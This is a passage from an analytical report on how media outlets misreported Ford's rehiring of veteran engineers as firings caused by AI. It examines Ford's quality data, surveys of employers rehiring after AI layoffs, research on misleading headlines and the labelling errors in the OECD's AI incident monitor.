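About half of Ford's lead over the industry average, 12.2 of 23 points, came from infotainment (the screen, audio and phone connections). Much of that probably came from better software, which had its own quality team. The veteran engineers may have helped with infotainment too, but they specialize in hardware, so their effect would more likely show up elsewhere.

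The IQS and the recall count can give opposite impressions of Ford's quality because they measure different vehicles and different faults. JD Power surveyed buyers of new 2026 models between June 2025 and May 2026, while most recalls concern vehicles that Ford designed and built years earlier. The Escape, for example, finished among the top three in its segment in the 2026 study, and six months later Ford recalled the 2020–2022 Escapes over carbon monoxide.

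Even a survey of those older Escapes when they were new would probably have missed the crack, which takes longer than 90 days to matter. The IQS also counts problems that will never cause a recall, such as an awkward cupholder. A good IQS score is therefore only weak evidence that the 2026 models will have few recalls in 2031. Galhotra called recall and warranty costs a lagging measure and told reporters he couldn't give a date for when recalls would start to fall.

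Ford has cited two other early measures. ClubAlfa's *Ford claims 2025 was a "great year" despite over 100 recall campaigns* reports that Ford predicted 10% fewer repairs per thousand vehicles for the 2025 model year. According to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, Ford also says warranty results for vehicles with up to three months in service have improved significantly since it began taking engines apart every day. Ford has not published figures for the warranty improvement.

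### What else Ford changed

The engineers were one of at least seven changes that Ford made in roughly the same years.

| Change | When | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams combined under Galhotra | 2023 | None mentioned |
| About two-thirds of senior leaders in these areas replaced | "Past few years" | None mentioned |
| About 350 technical specialists added | Mid-2023 to June 2026 | They help correct AI tools |
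| Work at suppliers' plants, then earlier design checks with suppliers | No dates given | None mentioned |
| Software tested in hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios | No date given | Some tests are AI-driven |
| Engine teardowns, daily instead of about every three months | No date given | Software chooses the engines |
| More inspection cameras on the line | 900 by October 2025; more than 1,000 by June 2026 | AI checks the images |

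Ford also more than doubled its safety and technical expert teams and introduced software audits, according to CBT News' *Ford posts record 152 recalls in 2025*. Ford credits its work with suppliers for a 30% drop in launch issues in a year.

The teardowns are the clearest example of AI and experienced staff working together. Software searches production data for unusual measurements, including ones within the permitted limits, and picks an engine for technicians to dismantle. In one teardown, engineers found that a clip holding a piston in place was badly fitted. They caught the fault early enough that only a few hundred vehicles were affected. Ford copied the daily teardowns from its engine plant in Valencia, Spain.

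Ford's IQS score improved as it used more AI for inspection, which counts against the idea that AI inspection was making its vehicles worse. This doesn't prove that the cameras helped, though, because several plants were using them by 2021 and Ford still ranked only about 15th among mainstream brands in 2023.

The same difficulty applies to the 350 engineers. Ford's ranking rose while it was hiring them, but it was also replacing managers, testing more software and visiting suppliers. Isolating the engineers' effect would require a comparison group, such as similar vehicles or parts that they did not review, and Ford has published no such comparison. For example, if Ford had started the weekly reviews with brakes and added seats a year later, it could compare problems with the two over that year.

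The timing makes it somewhat less likely that the specialists had a large effect on the 2026 score. JD Power began collecting its data in June 2025. If Ford hired at an even pace, it had added only about two-thirds of the 350 by then. New vehicles usually take years to develop, so many of the designs were probably settled before the later recruits arrived. The specialists may have a bigger effect on models Ford hasn't launched yet, but their reviews quite likely helped with the 2026 models too.

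Ford has an interest in telling a story about veterans and hard work, because it advertises its American workforce, and in praising the AI tools it is still buying. It has said that its record number of recalls came from looking harder for defects. NHTSA's pressure and the IQS result make that explanation partly credible.

The carbon monoxide recall fits this explanation poorly. *Ford, In Yet Another Recall, Bringing Back 704,000 Vehicles For Carbon Monoxide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a Ford review group received a report of exhaust odors in January 2023 and traced them to the cracked part. The group closed the inquiry the next month, despite as many as 169 related warranty claims, after deciding that the safety risk was not unreasonable. NHTSA says it learned of the defect through its oversight under the consent order and worked to secure the recall.

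## Other AI-layoff reversals and what a headline does to readers

When the Ford news broke, many readers already knew the story of a company that cuts staff for AI, regrets it and starts rehiring. The insurance trade site PropertyCasualty360 published *AI layoff regret is surging but will employees return* (2026) on 7 May. In early June, Barrientos wrote in *The AI Boomerang*, on Gadget Review, that two-thirds of companies that had laid off workers for AI were rehiring "some of those same employees". Later that month, Gadget Review ran the headline that Ford had fired its best engineers.

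Someone who knew this pattern could easily have assumed that Ford had fired engineers, even though its executives never mentioned a firing. But the pattern does not show why any particular editor chose a headline. An editor could instead have misread "hire back" or chosen words likely to attract clicks.

### Forecasts of rehiring

The two figures that such articles quote most often are predictions. In *Predictions 2026*, the research firm Forrester predicted that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Its later press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, changed "half" to "over half", although it was summarizing the same predictions.

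Gartner (2026), another research firm, predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different job titles. The forecast came from its customer service practice. In the same release, Gartner reported that only 20% of 321 customer service leaders surveyed in October 2025 had reduced agent staffing because of AI. If half of that 20% rehired, the reversals would involve about one in ten customer service operations.

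Eight months earlier, Gartner had made a different prediction that is easy to confuse with this one. It expected half of the organizations planning large cuts in customer service to abandon those plans by 2027 (Gartner, 2025). Those companies would have nobody to rehire because they would not have made the cuts. In the same release, Gartner also cited a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human agents.

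HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*, an article on a personnel-management site, combined the Gartner and Forrester forecasts and concluded that employers "may soon be hiring many of those workers back". But the two firms forecast that companies would refill the jobs, not that they would rehire the people they had dismissed. Forrester expected the jobs to go to cheaper workers, often in other countries. Many Ford headlines blurred the same distinction.

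Forrester also doubted that AI was the real reason for many layoffs. According to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*, it found that companies often cite AI when they are cutting jobs because of a weak economy or hopes for future technology. Ford's case is nearly the opposite, since Ford attributed its cuts to costs and electric vehicles, and other people blamed AI.

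### Surveys of employers

Other organizations surveyed employers about what they had already done. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, published *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Careerminds, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, published *AI-led layoffs* (2026). The recruitment agency Robert Half ran two more surveys, which TechSpot and HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* summarized.

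| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories, February–March 2025 | Cuts due to AI, and regret | 39% had made such cuts; 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Careerminds | 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | Share of cut roles refilled | 32.7% refilled a quarter to a half; 35.6% refilled more than half |
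| Robert Half, through TechSpot | 2,000 hiring managers | Rehiring for the same roles | About 29% of companies |
| Robert Half in Canada, through HRD | 1,365 hiring managers | Restoring the same or very similar jobs | 34% of employers that had cut jobs while first adopting AI |

Orgvue's survey is evidence of regret but not of rehiring. The leaders who admitted wrong decisions made up only about 21% of everyone surveyed (55% of 39%), which a headline about "55% of businesses" does not convey. ITPro attributes the same percentage to Forrester, for companies that regretted replacing staff with automation, but treats Orgvue's survey as separate research, so the two numbers may match by coincidence.

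Barrientos very probably got "two-thirds" by adding the two Careerminds percentages, which total 68.3%. But those percentages count roles, and a company can refill a role with someone new. Careerminds itself blurs the difference between refilling roles and rehiring people under the heading "Most organizations rehire laid-off employees within 6 months". Another heading gives the share of organizations that found the cuts cost more than they saved as 75%, but the text below it gives 30.9%, with a further 42.4% breaking even.

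About half of the Careerminds respondents also said their organization had rehired within six months, and only 2.1% said it took more than a year. A reader who knows these figures might expect Ford's hiring to have been as quick, but it took three years.

The larger Robert Half survey comes closest to what Charles Poon described. About 40% of the hiring managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. But an employer can discover either problem after many workers retire as easily as after a layoff.

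All three companies behind these surveys sell services to employers that are reorganizing or hiring, so they benefit when layoffs look risky. The results still make it likely that a fair number of companies have refilled jobs they cut for AI, but they are not evidence that Ford did.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Klarna

*The Boomerang*, a post by thesythesis.ai on the programmers' site DEV Community, says the Commonwealth Bank of Australia rehired 45 workers into the same roles after cutting them for AI. A blog post is a weak source, but the case it describes includes all the facts needed to support the layoff version of the Ford story: a known number of people lost their jobs, AI was the reason, and the same people returned to the same work. Nobody has published a comparable number for Ford.

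Klarna, the Swedish payments company to which Tom's Guide compared Ford, fits the layoff version less closely. Careerminds reports that Klarna's headcount dropped from 5,500 to 3,400 while the company was saying publicly that AI could do all the jobs people do. Klarna celebrated $10 million in savings, but customers became less satisfied, and by mid-2025 its chief executive was hiring for those roles again.

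Like Ford, Klarna trusted automation too much and then went back to people. The main difference is that Klarna presented AI as a substitute for staff, while Ford's executives announced no such plan for their engineers. Mistakes at Ford can also take longer to notice. A Klarna customer can complain about a chatbot's bad answer the same day, but a badly designed car may take years to develop a worn hose.

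Even Klarna's case is less clear than its reputation suggests. Readers can't tell from "dropped" or "left" how 2,100 people stopped working there, or from "rehiring those roles" whether the same people came back.

### Experiments on misleading headlines

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a misleading headline still affects people who then read an accurate article. The misleading headlines were true but stressed a minor point. In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students in Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline about the fall, and the others saw one about the rise, such as "Number of Burglaries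 Going Up".

On a test afterward, the students who saw the misleading headline answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for the others. They still drew sound conclusions from these factual stories, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). They apparently noticed the mismatch and allowed for it. With opinion pieces, the headline affected readers' inferences but not their memory.

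In the second experiment, 47 students read crime reports, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, students rated the victim's face more negatively. 5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think?* (2015), a repost of the *New Yorker* article, notes that both the text and the caption identified the person correctly. It concludes that subtle misinformation seems to do more damage than blatant misinformation, which readers can spot and correct for.

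Larger experiments have since compared people who saw only a headline with people who read the whole article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues, 2022) reports two, one with about 630 US adults and another with 1,674. Each participant saw an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or one phrased as a question, either alone or with the article. In the larger experiment, one accurate headline was "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice", and its exaggerated version left out the percentage and the mice.

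The participants in that experiment then answered three true-or-false comprehension questions. Reading the article raised the average score by about half a point out of three, but even among those who read it, an exaggerated headline lowered the score by 0.17 points compared with an accurate one. In the smaller experiment, the type of headline made no significant difference to comprehension among people who read the article, though those who saw misleading headlines remembered its facts less well.

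A headline's tone seems to matter less than its facts. In *Framing the News*, Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026) had students read articles with positive or negative headlines that matched or clashed with the article's tone. In the first sample of 143, a positive headline with a negative article improved comprehension, contrary to the researchers' expectations, but the effect disappeared in a second sample of 191. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the researchers varied the emotional wording and kept the facts constant.

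A headline's effect can also change with time. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, reports on five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues with Chinese participants. People were at first less inclined to believe health headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!", but they believed them more when the researchers asked again two weeks later or, in one experiment, 54 days later. This happened even when they had read a full article. The claims were true, so the experiments did not test whether belief in false claims grows in the same way.

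### Readers of the Ford headlines

None of these researchers tested headlines about Ford, and most measured the effects within minutes. Their results make it quite likely that some people who saw only "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers" believed it, and suggest that an accurate article would have corrected part of that impression. The results can't show how many people the Ford headlines misled.

The Ford articles may have corrected their headlines less well than the articles in the experiments did. The burglary story said that burglaries had fallen over the long term, so an attentive reader could see that the headline was misleading. The more careful Ford articles mostly said that engineers had "left", which doesn't rule out firing, and a reader who had just read the headline would probably take it as a polite word for "fired". Al Bawaba's article repeated the headline's claim in its text.

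Many people probably never read the article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a paper on misleading previews, cites a finding that people share more than 75% of links on social media without clicking them. Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere, but the figure suggests that link previews matter. BGR's search description, which mentions a firing, therefore matters more than its place in the page's code would suggest.

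Mild distortions can also do more harm overall than outright falsehoods if more people see them. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on what Facebook users saw. According to *Study*, a report from the public-health research center CIDRAP, factual but misleading posts reduced the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine 46 times as much as posts fact-checkers had flagged as false. No one has made such an estimate for Ford. But "rehired" was far more common in the headlines than "fired", so it may have spread the wrong idea more widely, even though it was closer to the truth.

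More exact headlines might not have lost the outlets any readers. *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes an experiment in which 399 people saw misleading or corrected headlines. The corrections added signs of uncertainty, restored missing context or removed emotional language. They helped people interpret the news correctly without reducing engagement, and removing emotional language worked best. Adding "over three years" to the Ford headlines would have restored some of the context.

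### The OECD's incident monitor

The coverage influenced an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. As of 26 June 2026, the entry grouped 11 articles under an AI-generated summary. According to the summary, Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI-driven systems for quality control and diagnostics, which resulted in "significant quality issues, 94 recalls, and safety incidents". Ford had not said on the call that it replaced engineers.

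The summary seems to combine the strongest claims in the group. The word "replaced" appears in Neowin's headline, and the 94 recalls and safety incidents match the monitor's note on the Gadget Review article. A reader of the summary can't tell that these claims came from different articles, or that other articles in the group didn't make them.

The monitor also labels each article an "AI incident" when an AI system has contributed to harm, an "AI hazard" when harm is plausible but has not happened, or "complementary information" when the article provides background or updates. It labeled seven of the Ford articles incidents and four complementary information.

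Bloomberg's report appears in the group twice, once from its business site and once from Bloomberg Law, with different labels for the same events at Ford. According to the note on the business version, the shortcomings of Ford's AI "did not directly or indirectly cause any harm". The note on the Bloomberg Law version cites "significant financial and operational harm" and classifies the article as an incident. The text of the two versions may have differed, or the software may have classified similar text differently.

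The monitor was also inconsistent about recalls. It classified The Verge's article as complementary information because, according to its note, the article's mentions of quality problems and recalls included no injury or other qualifying harm. But it classified a Breitbart article as an incident, with a note that counted the same kinds of problems as harm to property and consumers.

These labels therefore reflect how each article described Ford, and how the software read it, more than what Ford did. The seven incident labels are also not independent confirmations, since most of the articles rely on the same press call. The monitor labeled the whole entry an incident as well, but its stated reason only repeats the note on the *Inc.* article word for word.

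In the copy of 26 June, the OECD entry lists physical injury among the types of harm. Anyone who used the entry to count injuries caused by AI would have included Ford's quality tools, although the only crashes it mentions involved a driver-assist system. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that the information does not represent its official views or those of its member countries. The copy predates the publication of Ford's statements in *Fortune* and Motor1, and the OECD may have revised the entry since.
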